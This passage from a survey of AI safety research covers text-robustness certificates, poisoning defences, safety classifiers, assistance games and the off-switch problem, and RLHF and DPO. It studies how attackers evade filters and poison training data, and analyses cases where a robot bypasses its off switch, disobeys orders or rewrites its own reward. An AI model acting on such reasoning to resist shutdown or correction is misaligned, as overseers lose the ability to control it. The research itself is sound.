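where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. For one changed word Δ is 0.80, and for two it is 0.97. In the worst case the attacker controls the answer on every copy that shows a changed word. With two possible labels, a proof needs more than half of the votes to be out of the attacker's reach, so it has to hide more than half of the sentence. Showing only two words of the 20 brings Δ down to 0.10, but two random words seldom reveal whether a film review is favourable.

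The published text methods make the worst case less severe by multiplying Δ by a constant, γ, which represents how strongly the model's answers depend on the copies that show a changed word. Wang, Jin and colleagues also try to preserve the meaning of the text. Their method first uses a language model to pick out the most informative words, then swaps some of these for synonyms and discards copies whose meaning has drifted. It obtains larger certified radii with less computation than earlier methods. But it calculates the radius on the shortened text, so the proof doesn't directly cover changes to what the user typed. Those changes might alter which words the model picks out.

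*CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such certificates hold up on three open mixture-of-experts models with 14 to 42 billion weights. In these models, as in many large language models, a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The study certified 100 film reviews and 100 news items with two existing smoothing methods, then ran three standard attacks within the certified radius.

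The attacks broke 33% to 39% of the certificates on the film reviews, although the methods were set to allow a failure rate of 10%. The true share is probably higher, because the attacks searched only some of the permitted changes. On the news items, the attacks broke 8% to 30% of the certificates.

Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the violations to the router. Small changes in the text sent more than half of its pieces to a different set of experts, so the method was in effect certifying several networks at once. To fix this, they first prove that the router will stay within a limited pool of experts, then certify the model restricted to that pool. In the best cases this cut observed violations from more than 30% to zero, but the new method also issued far fewer certificates. On one model it certified 22 of 100 reviews, compared with 86 for the older method, and zero failures among 22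 is still compatible with a true failure rate of 10%.

The router is probably not the main cause. Smoothing uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so a valid smoothing proof holds whatever happens inside the model. These experiments hid only 20% of the words. At that rate, by the counting argument above, a worst-case proof for a two-label task is impossible for even one changed word in an ordinary sentence. Yet the existing methods certified between 86% and 96% of the reviews. They could do so only by relying on the constant γ, which the researchers estimate from samples.

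The new method shows a similar weakness. When Wang, Gao and colleagues enlarged the pool of experts from 12 to 24 on one model, violations rose from 6% to 45%. A larger pool should affect how many inputs qualify for a valid proof, but it should not make the proofs fail more often. All three models were mixtures of experts, so the experiment lacks an ordinary model for comparison. It is convincing evidence that current text certificates can fail badly, but much weaker evidence about the cause.

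Other researchers have turned to proving robustness against random changes, such as typing errors and altered formatting. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) found in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that such changes shift a model's internal values in a consistent direction, and that subtracting the average shift can make its answers steadier. Their certificates, for models with seven or eight billion weights, do not require running the model repeatedly for each prompt. The certificates do not cover deliberate searches for the most damaging typing error.

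*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) considers attackers who tamper with the training data. Its method divides the data into separate portions, trains a model on each, and has the models vote on every word. One corrupted example can affect only one model. If 35 of 50 models vote for one word and 15 for another, an attacker would have to switch ten votes to change the result, so the result is safe against nine corrupted examples.

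Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish two guarantees. Stability means that no word of the output can change, while validity means that an attacker can't cause a particular harmful output. Validity is closer to what a company needs when an agent is about to transfer money. They certified validity for an agent's calls to other software with up to 0.5% of the training data corrupted. In tests of practical attacks, voting among the models cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The operator has to run every model to produce each word, and they acknowledge that the resulting delay is still an open problem.

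### What developers use instead

Frontier developers rely on safeguards whose strength they measure by experiment. Adversarial training is the one most closely related to certificates, because it aims at the same quantity:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of allowed changes, δ is one such change, x is the input and y is the right answer. Training looks for weights θ that keep the error L low even after the worst change. Researchers usually can't calculate the worst change exactly. Adversarial training uses the strongest attack it can find, which may underestimate the worst-case error. A certificate instead uses a proven upper limit on that error, which may be too high. Finding an attack takes much less computation than proving a limit, and it works on a model of any size. With language models, developers train the model to respond safely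 to the prompts that defeated it in testing and to similar ones.

Safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, need no access to the main model's weights and can be replaced in a few days when someone finds a way around them. Developers judge them by the share of attacks that get through. If 1,000 test attacks all fail, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 0.3%. That figure doesn't apply to new kinds of attack, a weakness that certificates were meant to remove.

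People who attack language models rarely make only small changes to the input. Someone who wants forbidden help can rewrite the entire request, put it in another language or spread it over a long conversation. A proof that changing two words cannot alter the output doesn't cover any of these attacks. A certificate that did would have to apply to every request with a certain meaning, and nobody has a mathematical description of that set.

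One of the contest's problem sets involves certifying a filter. It contains two networks, with about 4,000 weights each, that classify sentences after a language model has converted each sentence into 30 numbers. One of the networks, for example, picks out medical questions. The proposers suggest that a verified filter of this kind could screen requests to a larger system. For each sentence, they generated rewordings, converted those to numbers too, and asked for a proof covering the smallest box that contains them all. Such a proof covers many rewordings at once, but a new one may fall outside the box, and the language model that converts the sentences remains unverified.

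Bound propagation has reached the second step of the adoption scale, since independent groups run one another's tools every year. The largest network in the 2025 contest has 138 million weights, while the smallest language model in the mixture-of-experts study has 14 billion. Randomized smoothing has reached the third step through tests on open language models, with the poor results described above. No frontier developer has visibly adopted either method. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their containment, monitoring, classifiers and red-teaming at length but report no certificates of this kind, so substantial use is unlikely. Neither company has said that it tried certification and gave it up.

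## Assistance games: machines that are uncertain about what people want

A certificate can keep a network's answer steady, but it doesn't help if the network is pursuing the wrong goal. Assistance games address this problem by having a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows.

Designers usually specify an objective for the machine to optimize. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recall the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for picking up dirt. It earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt and picking it up again. They propose instead a robot whose fixed aim is to get a person as much as possible of what she wants, without being told what that is. The robot has to learn it from her behaviour.

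### The players and the hidden goal

The game has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and both players' actions. It also has a set of possible goals. The actual goal is θ, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward when the person does aᴴ and the robot does aᴿ in state s.

At the start, chance picks a state and a goal. The person sees θ and the robot doesn't, though both know how likely each goal was. In every round the players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. Together they try to maximise

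E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where Rₜ is the reward in round t, E is the average over everything uncertain, and γ, a number between zero and one, sets how much later rewards count.

Alan Fern and colleagues published a similar model in 2014, in which the machine cannot see the user's goal. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the older model treats the user as part of the environment. Their own model makes her a player who can change her behaviour to help the robot learn.

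In their example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot learns only that she prefers paperclips, so it makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, and the robot takes this to mean that she values them about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on the items she makes and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

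Standard inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal by assuming that she acts as if she were alone, so it does not account for this kind of teaching. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports another case, from a simulated kitchen, in which the person sometimes does best to wait because picking up an ingredient would probably mislead the robot about the recipe.

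### Turning the game into a planning problem

The game becomes simpler if the person's policy is fixed, meaning that for each state and goal she chooses each action with a known probability. The robot can then treat her as part of the environment. It faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard planning problem in which the planner cannot see the whole state. Here the hidden part is θ, and each of her actions is evidence about it:

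new probability of θ ∝ old probability of θ × probability that she would act this way if her goal were θ

Suppose the robot thinks she is equally likely to want tea or coffee. If coffee drinkers reach for the grinder nine times in ten and tea drinkers once in ten, seeing her reach for it raises the probability of coffee from 50% to 90%. The robot then plans for both possibilities, weighting each by its probability and accounting for the value of learning more. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits Rohin Shah and colleagues with proving in 2020 that finding the robot's best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving this kind of planning problem.

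For the case where both players can choose their policies, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who instructs them in advance. This again gives a POMDP, with one hidden state for each combination of world state and goal. But each instruction must specify what the person does under every possible goal, so ten goals and ten human actions already give ten billion possible instructions. This helps explain why early experiments used very small games.

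### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

The program's best-known result concerns shutdown. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on because, in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision about whether a robot should take an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

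If the robot doesn't wait, the best it can expect is the larger of E[U] and zero. A person who judges perfectly allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from deferring to her is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and zero, so its average is at least as large as both the average of U and zero. If the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm, the gain is positive.

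Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, so without the person the robot would switch itself off and get zero. A person with perfect judgment would allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Suppose she judges rightly only with probability q. Waiting is then worth 6q − 8(1 − q) = 14q − 8, which is negative when q is below 4/7, or about 57%. A robot that stops deferring at that point switches itself off, which is harmless. It bypasses the switch only if acting has a positive expected value. If the good outcome instead has probability 0.8, acting at once is worth 4 and waiting is worth 12q − 4, so the robot acts without waiting for her if she judges rightly less than two-thirds of the time.

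Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

gain from deferring = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(overruled)

Here π′(U) measures how much more readily the person allows an action as its value to her rises, and P(overruled) is the chance that she goes against the robot's best guess. The robot does better by deferring when it is very uncertain and her decisions closely follow what is good for her. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is in the opposite position, because it has little uncertainty about what to do and the toddler's decisions are a poor guide to what is good for the toddler.

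In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but choose worse, and its choices suffered more when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

### Mistaken orders and mistaken models

In the off-switch result, whether the robot obeys depends on its estimate of the person's judgment. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that when a person gives a series of orders, a robot with the right model of her does at least as well on average by inferring what she wants as by always obeying, and does better whenever she makes mistakes. The whole advantage comes from disobeying. As the robot learns, it follows fewer of her mistaken orders, until it obeys only orders that match what it would have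 chosen itself.

This independence can do harm when the robot's model is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated robots that judged actions by a list of features that a person might care about. Robots whose list included irrelevant features obeyed more than they should have but still did better than blindly obedient robots. Those whose list was missing features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient robots.

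They propose a test for features missing from a robot's model. A robot that estimates a person's goal from a single order should nearly always agree with that order. In the simulations, the robot therefore obeyed the first ten orders and checked separately whether its model could explain each one. If the model often failed, the robot kept obeying. This improved the results for robots whose models lacked features, without noticeably worsening them for the others. For now, they advise robots to "err on the side of obedience".

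*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) builds such exceptions into the definition of the problem, requiring only that a machine accept shutdown in specified circumstances. This addresses the toddler example, but someone still has to specify the circumstances correctly.

Ryan Carey's objection is more damaging because it concerns errors that a robot may be unable to notice. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives an example in which a safe action is worth 1 to the person, while a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates the −50 as +54. This robot calculates that the risky action is better in both cases, so no order can change its choice. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of all games. That is an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the 2 she could gain at most.

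A shutdown command doesn't help, since the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it. Hard-wiring the robot to obey the command raises the person's average result to 0.9, but the problem returns if the robot can avoid situations in which she could give the command. Carey also considers giving the robot as much reward for shutting down as it expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, for instance because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

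The off-switch theorem remains true, but it assumes that the robot's probabilities are right given the evidence. Carey points out that people want an off switch mainly for when other precautions have failed, and a mistake in those probabilities is one such failure. He would rather rely on one small, verified piece of code than on the correctness of everything the robot believes about human goals. His examples show that a robot with such errors can lose all incentive to accept shutdown, but not how often real systems would have them.

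*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a broader negative result about corrigible agents, which let people correct them or switch them off. Nate Soares and colleagues set out criteria for corrigibility in 2015, and the 2025 paper shows that no single reward can make an agent meet five such criteria in every setting of a certain class. In these settings, the agent can permanently replace its reward with a constant more than twice as high as anything it could otherwise earn. The theorem doesn't straightforwardly apply to the ideal assistance game, because the reward there depends on what the person really wants, which the robot can't rewrite. It is more relevant to an actual machine that learns from a signal it can tamper with.

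### What happens when the robot knows more

A robot that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this as the objection that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raised against CHAI's approach. Suppose the robot becomes 99% sure that U is +10 and sees a 1% chance that it is −20. By the formula for deferring, acting at once is then worth 9.7 and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 9.9, so the gain from waiting shrinks to 0.2. If the person judges correctly less than 98% of the time, the robot does better by acting at once.

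Even a small burden on the person would then outweigh the benefit of asking. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the original result holds only if giving feedback places no burden on the human, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). If the burden on the person's time and attention exceeds 0.2, the 99%-sure robot acts at once even when her judgment is perfect.

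Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a related weakness themselves. In their game, the robot can learn about U only by letting the person decide. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

A robot that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correcting, as defenders of assistance games can reply, but one that has become certain of something false still does. This is Carey's problem again. In the discussion of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a commenter imagines an AI convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the AI concludes that the user is embarrassed about having such plain tastes. More evidence won't necessarily help, because the AI interprets it through its mistaken model. Uncertainty about goals is therefore useful while a machine is learning, but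 it protects poorly against a flaw in how the machine learns.

Garber and colleagues at CHAI found that a robot can have a good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person if each knows something the other doesn't. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

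| User's system | Running old-type code | Running new-type code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This plan is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant can do better by running old code without asking and waiting only when it has new code. The user's answers stay the same, and the plan is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

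Letting the assistant tell her the type of code would solve the problem. She could then refuse in exactly the two bad cases, and always waiting would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. More generally, the assistant can always defer if it can share everything it has observed. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial remedies, such as giving the person more information, giving the assistant less, or allowing them only short messages, can each make the best plan involve less deference. They still assume free feedback and a single decision. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for a person of limited rationality and finds that the robot will then leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. It also assumes that both players start from the same known probabilities, which is unlikely in practice.

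### Building houses in Minecraft

For years researchers tested assistance games on toy problems, usually with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues, all at Berkeley, then tested them in a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the person sees the plan. Both players earn a point each time either one correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point for each mistake.

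The researchers first trained an assistant with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that directly adjusts a network to favor actions that have earned more reward. This didn't help, as a simulated person needed 200 actions to place and remove blocks when working alone and 203 with the assistant. After some adjustments, including rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, the best PPO version reduced this to 191. Rewarding the assistant this way also carries a risk, because it may gain by stopping the person from building.

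Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because the reward was too noisy. The reward depended partly on what the person did, and even a sensible guess about the person's plan was often wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that touching blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. PPO also had to learn to predict the plan and act on its predictions at the same time.

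AssistanceZero separates these two jobs. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. One part of AssistanceZero's network predicts which block belongs at each location, and another predicts what the person will do next. A search procedure uses both predictions to try out sequences of moves. Other parts of the network learn from the search which moves are promising and how well a position is likely to turn out.

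With AssistanceZero, the simulated person needed 158 actions instead of 200, and the pair completed 80% of the house on average instead of 71%. The assistant did equally well when the researchers turned off the search after training. This is encouraging for larger systems, because the search takes the most computation and may be necessary only in training.

The quality of the simulated person matters too. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared several ways of imitating them. After three minutes, real people had finished 25% of a house. A simulated builder trained with PPO to maximise reward finished 79% in that time, while one that only copied the recordings finished 9%. A third, which combined imitation with search, finished 26%, close to the real people's figure, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

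They then tested AssistanceZero with 16 people, each of whom built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. In the other four, done in random order, each person worked alone, with AssistanceZero, with a rival AI assistant and with an expert human assistant. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On average, participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the rival and 4.0 for the human expert. When someone removed a misplaced block, AssistanceZero often removed similar mistakes too.

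The experiment shows that assistance games can work with an enormous number of goals. It is weaker evidence that they are better than the methods companies use. The assistant used for comparison had learned to imitate a human helper from only a few recorded sessions, and the researchers did not run RLHF because people would have struggled to compare single moves. The study measured helpfulness but did not test whether the assistant would accept being switched off.

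### Learning with a guarantee

AssistanceZero comes with no proof that it will find a good strategy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) gives algorithms that do come with such a proof. In its version of the game, the person's preference can change from round to round. In each round, she sees her preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive a reward between zero and one. They have to develop a shared code in which her actions both do useful work and show the assistant what she wants.

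With ten preferences, ten human actions and ten assistant actions, there are 10²⁰ possible codes, or pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid checking them one by one by using submodularity, or diminishing returns. The person picks whichever available combination of her action and the assistant's response best suits her current preference, so adding another combination helps less when many are already available. Efficient algorithms for such problems can guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

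In the combined method, the person's algorithm repeatedly calculates a good pair of policies and follows her half, which it rarely changes. The assistant uses a general learning algorithm that can adapt to occasional changes. Over T rounds, their total reward is at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree beforehand on how sequences of her actions translate into assistant policies, the shortfall grows only as about √T.

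"Provably optimal" refers to what an efficient algorithm can guarantee. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% with a similarly shrinking shortfall unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. The √T rate is also the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors.

These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The person's preferences may change, but the whole sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins, so the assistant's actions can't influence what she later wants. The assistant must see the true reward after every round. The person must also follow her half of the method, which no ordinary user would do.

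Learning could also take a very long time. With ten actions on each side, the bound guarantees an average shortfall of at most 0.1 only after about a trillion rounds, ignoring logarithms and an unstated constant. Agreeing on the translation beforehand reduces this to about four million. Actual learning may be much faster than these worst-case figures, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### What a language-model version would need

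Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train a language model using an assistance game. Messages would replace moves, and a large collection of written task descriptions would supply the hidden goals. One language model would play the user, and another would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, because it wouldn't know the task at first and would be trying to complete it over a whole conversation. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of software tests, some of which the user never sees.

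Three parts of this plan are still unproven. The task descriptions would have to cover what people want, or the assistant would have the equivalent of Milli's missing features. The simulated user would have to behave like real users, and in Minecraft, achieving this for a single, well-defined task took several attempts and recordings of real people. The judge would have to be hard to fool. Minecraft gave the researchers an exact score for every block, but a language model acting as judge can make mistakes, and the assistant could learn to exploit them even though it would no longer gain by fooling the user.

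AssistanceZero is on the first step of the adoption scale. Its code and models are public, so other groups can try to reproduce the results. Laidlaw and colleagues leave language models to future work and report no trial by a frontier developer. A lack of ties to these developers is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Pieter Abbeel, one of the four researchers behind the off-switch game, listed both OpenAI and Berkeley as affiliations on that paper.

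## Reward learning: from inferring goals to training on human preferences

Frontier developers have adopted reward learning, which is closely related to assistance games but usually doesn't treat the person as a second player. Academics first used it to learn from experts' actions, and companies later made it a standard part of training chat models. Frontier developers haven't visibly adopted assistance games.

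### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem by assuming that a person already behaves optimally and asking which reward she could be maximizing.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses self-driving cars to illustrate the appeal of inverse reinforcement learning. To write a reward by hand, a designer would have to list everything a good driver cares about and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates those weights from recordings of people driving.

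Suppose the person always takes action 1. Ng and Russell proved that her behaviour is optimal only if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state. P₁ and Pₐ give the chances of moving from one state to another under each action, I is the identity matrix, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total future reward from each state if she keeps taking her usual action. The condition therefore means she could never gain by departing from that action.

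Many rewards satisfy this condition. If someone can spend each day at home or at the beach and always chooses the beach, the condition reduces to R(beach) ≥ R(home). Rewards of 1 for the beach and 0 for home fit, and so do 1 and 0.99. Zero for both also fits, because any behaviour is optimal when all rewards are equal.

Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by favoring rewards that make the observed action much better than the next best one, with a penalty on large rewards. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, can solve this efficiently. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is small, the solution is 1 for the beach and −1 for home. These values depend more on the selection rule than on what the person did.

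Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a machine can perform almost as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, without identifying that reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from other cars, a machine that matches the expert's average on every feature earns the same total reward as the expert, whatever the weights are.

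Both methods need someone who can demonstrate the task. People can recognise a good backflip by a simulated robot, but hardly anyone could control its joints well enough to make it do one.

### Scores and rankings instead of demonstrations

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) let a person train a program by scoring what it had just done. The program learned to predict those scores and chose the action with the highest predicted score. In Tetris, it cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, learning about ten times faster than the best programs that had no human trainer.

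In France, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) introduced *APRIL*, a method that required even less of the person. They had robot swarms in mind, where an expert can tell whether the swarm moves well but can't write a reward for each robot or show it what to do. The robot demonstrates a behaviour, and the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. The robot then updates its model of her preferences and uses it to choose the next behaviour to show her.

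The model represented each demonstration by the share of time the robot spent in each kind of situation. The method then searched for weights on those situations that gave the preferred demonstrations higher totals. *APRIL* added a way to choose demonstrations that were promising and informative. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy in two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and planning a cancer treatment.

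*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the modern form of RLHF to this preference-based reinforcement learning. By 2012, academics had the main RLHF loop of showing behaviour, collecting comparisons, fitting a reward and improving the behaviour. They were mostly looking for easier ways to program robots and game players, so safety programs can't take credit for all of this work.

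### What OpenAI and DeepMind added in 2017

Christiano, Leike and colleagues acknowledge in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's. They say their main contribution was making it work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks. They took their way of asking for comparisons largely from Aaron Wilson and colleagues, who had tested it on simulated feedback in 2012.

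Akrour's group had worked with small problems and rewards that were weighted sums of features. The 2017 team used Atari games, with no hand-designed features, and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts. It also had people compare video clips one or two seconds long instead of whole demonstrations. It collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but needed less than ten times as much human time.

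Three processes ran side by side. The agent acted and learned to earn more predicted reward, people compared pairs of clips from its recent behaviour, and a second network adjusted its reward predictions to fit their choices. To turn choices into rewards, the team used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians had published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

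Here r(A) is the total predicted reward over clip A, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the two clips have equal rewards, there is a 50% chance that the person prefers A. The chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

The team trained the reward network by minimizing −log P for the choices people made, where P is the predicted chance of each choice. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance never rose above 95%. This kept one careless answer from distorting the rewards too much.

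The contractors spent three to five seconds on each comparison, so the 700 comparisons behind each robotics result took between 35 minutes and an hour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With about an hour of feedback, the team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function.

The team found that people had to keep giving feedback during training. Otherwise the agent could discover behaviour that the reward network overrated, and no new comparison would correct the mistake.

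Christiano and colleagues note that their method could count as a special case of an assistance game in which the person may act only by stating preferences. The connection is fairly loose, because the person in their experiments doesn't plan how to teach, and the agent maximizes its predicted reward without weighing the value of learning more. In practice, the method draws much more on the work of the earlier preference-learning groups.

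### From video clips to chat models

Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, later recalled that OpenAI built a small language-model version in 2017 but found it too unpromising to scale up. A larger team finished its first project on language models in 2019, and others then worked on applying the method to products. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the recipe for InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022, as the standard early version. It has three stages:

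1. **Instruction tuning.** The model learns to answer questions by imitating about 10,000 examples, written mainly by people.
2. **Reward modelling.** People compare answers to the same prompt. A second model, which starts as a copy of the first, learns to predict their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The first model answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

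In the third stage, the model maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ∥ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r(x, y) its predicted reward, π the model in training and π_ref the model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how much π differs from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers from π, and it is zero if both models give every answer the same probability. β sets how heavily training penalizes this difference.

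The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to the ones people have compared. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The starting model gives A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, and the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 0. Without a penalty, training would make the model always answer A. With the penalty, the best compromise raises A's probability to 0.65 when β = 1 and to 0.93 when β = 0.5. If the reward model has overrated A, the stronger penalty (β = 1) limits the damage.

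Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Lambert illustrated its effect by giving two large models of the same size the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A Llama model with only pretraining named George W. Bush and then continued with unrelated fragments of web text. Tülu 3, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

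Instruction tuning explains part of that difference, but it can only train a model to imitate example answers. RLHF also trains the model on which of two acceptable answers is better and which kinds to avoid. Lambert reports that the effects of RLHF carry over to new subjects much better than those of instruction tuning.

The companies contributed money and engineering as well as ideas. Lambert estimates the necessary data budget at roughly $100,000 to $1 million, more than open research groups could afford, and recalls that many companies doubted they needed RLHF. Anthropic was an exception and published extensively on it in 2022. RLHF is clearly on the fourth step of the adoption scale. Inverse reinforcement learning has no comparable place in the recipe, because the instruction-tuning stage copies people's answers without inferring a reward from them.

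### Removing the reward model

A year after InstructGPT, a university group found a much cheaper way to learn from the same comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, all at Stanford, showed that the model can learn from them without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from a result that earlier researchers had already derived. The policy that best balances reward against drift is

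π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, take the starting probability of each answer, multiply it by exp(r/β), and divide by whatever makes the results add up to one. That divisor is the normalizing term:

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), added up over every possible answer y

In the example with two answers and β = 1, the products are 0.2 × e² = 1.478 and 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8. Their sum, Z, is 2.278, so the new probabilities are 0.649 and 0.351. For a real language model, the sum is impractical to compute because it covers every text the model could write.

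Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round to express the reward in terms of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The troublesome Z is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and the two answers have the same prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other therefore cancels β log Z(x):

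r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log(π*(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π*(B|x)/π_ref(B|x))

The example confirms this. The two logarithms, log(0.649/0.2) = 1.18 and log(0.351/0.8) = −0.82, differ by 2, which is also the gap between the original rewards.

DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the model to make people's actual choices likely. If people preferred A, the loss is

−log σ(β log(π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)))

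Training starts with π equal to π_ref, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose one update raises A's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowers B's from 0.8 to 0.7. The logarithms become 0.41 and −0.13, the predicted chance rises to 63%, and the loss falls to 0.46. The next update from this comparison will be weaker, because DPO weights each comparison by how wrong the model is about it. The researchers found that a language model could degenerate without this weighting.

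A single comparison would keep pushing A's probability towards one, but disagreement among people stops this. If 88% of them prefer A, the loss is lowest when A's probability is 0.649, which is exactly where RLHF would have ended with a perfect reward model.

In tests on models with up to six billion parameters, DPO beat PPO-based RLHF at controlling a text's sentiment, and matched or beat it at summarizing and answering single questions. But ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so nobody corrects the model on the new kinds of answer it starts to give. The 2017 experiments had pointed to this weakness.

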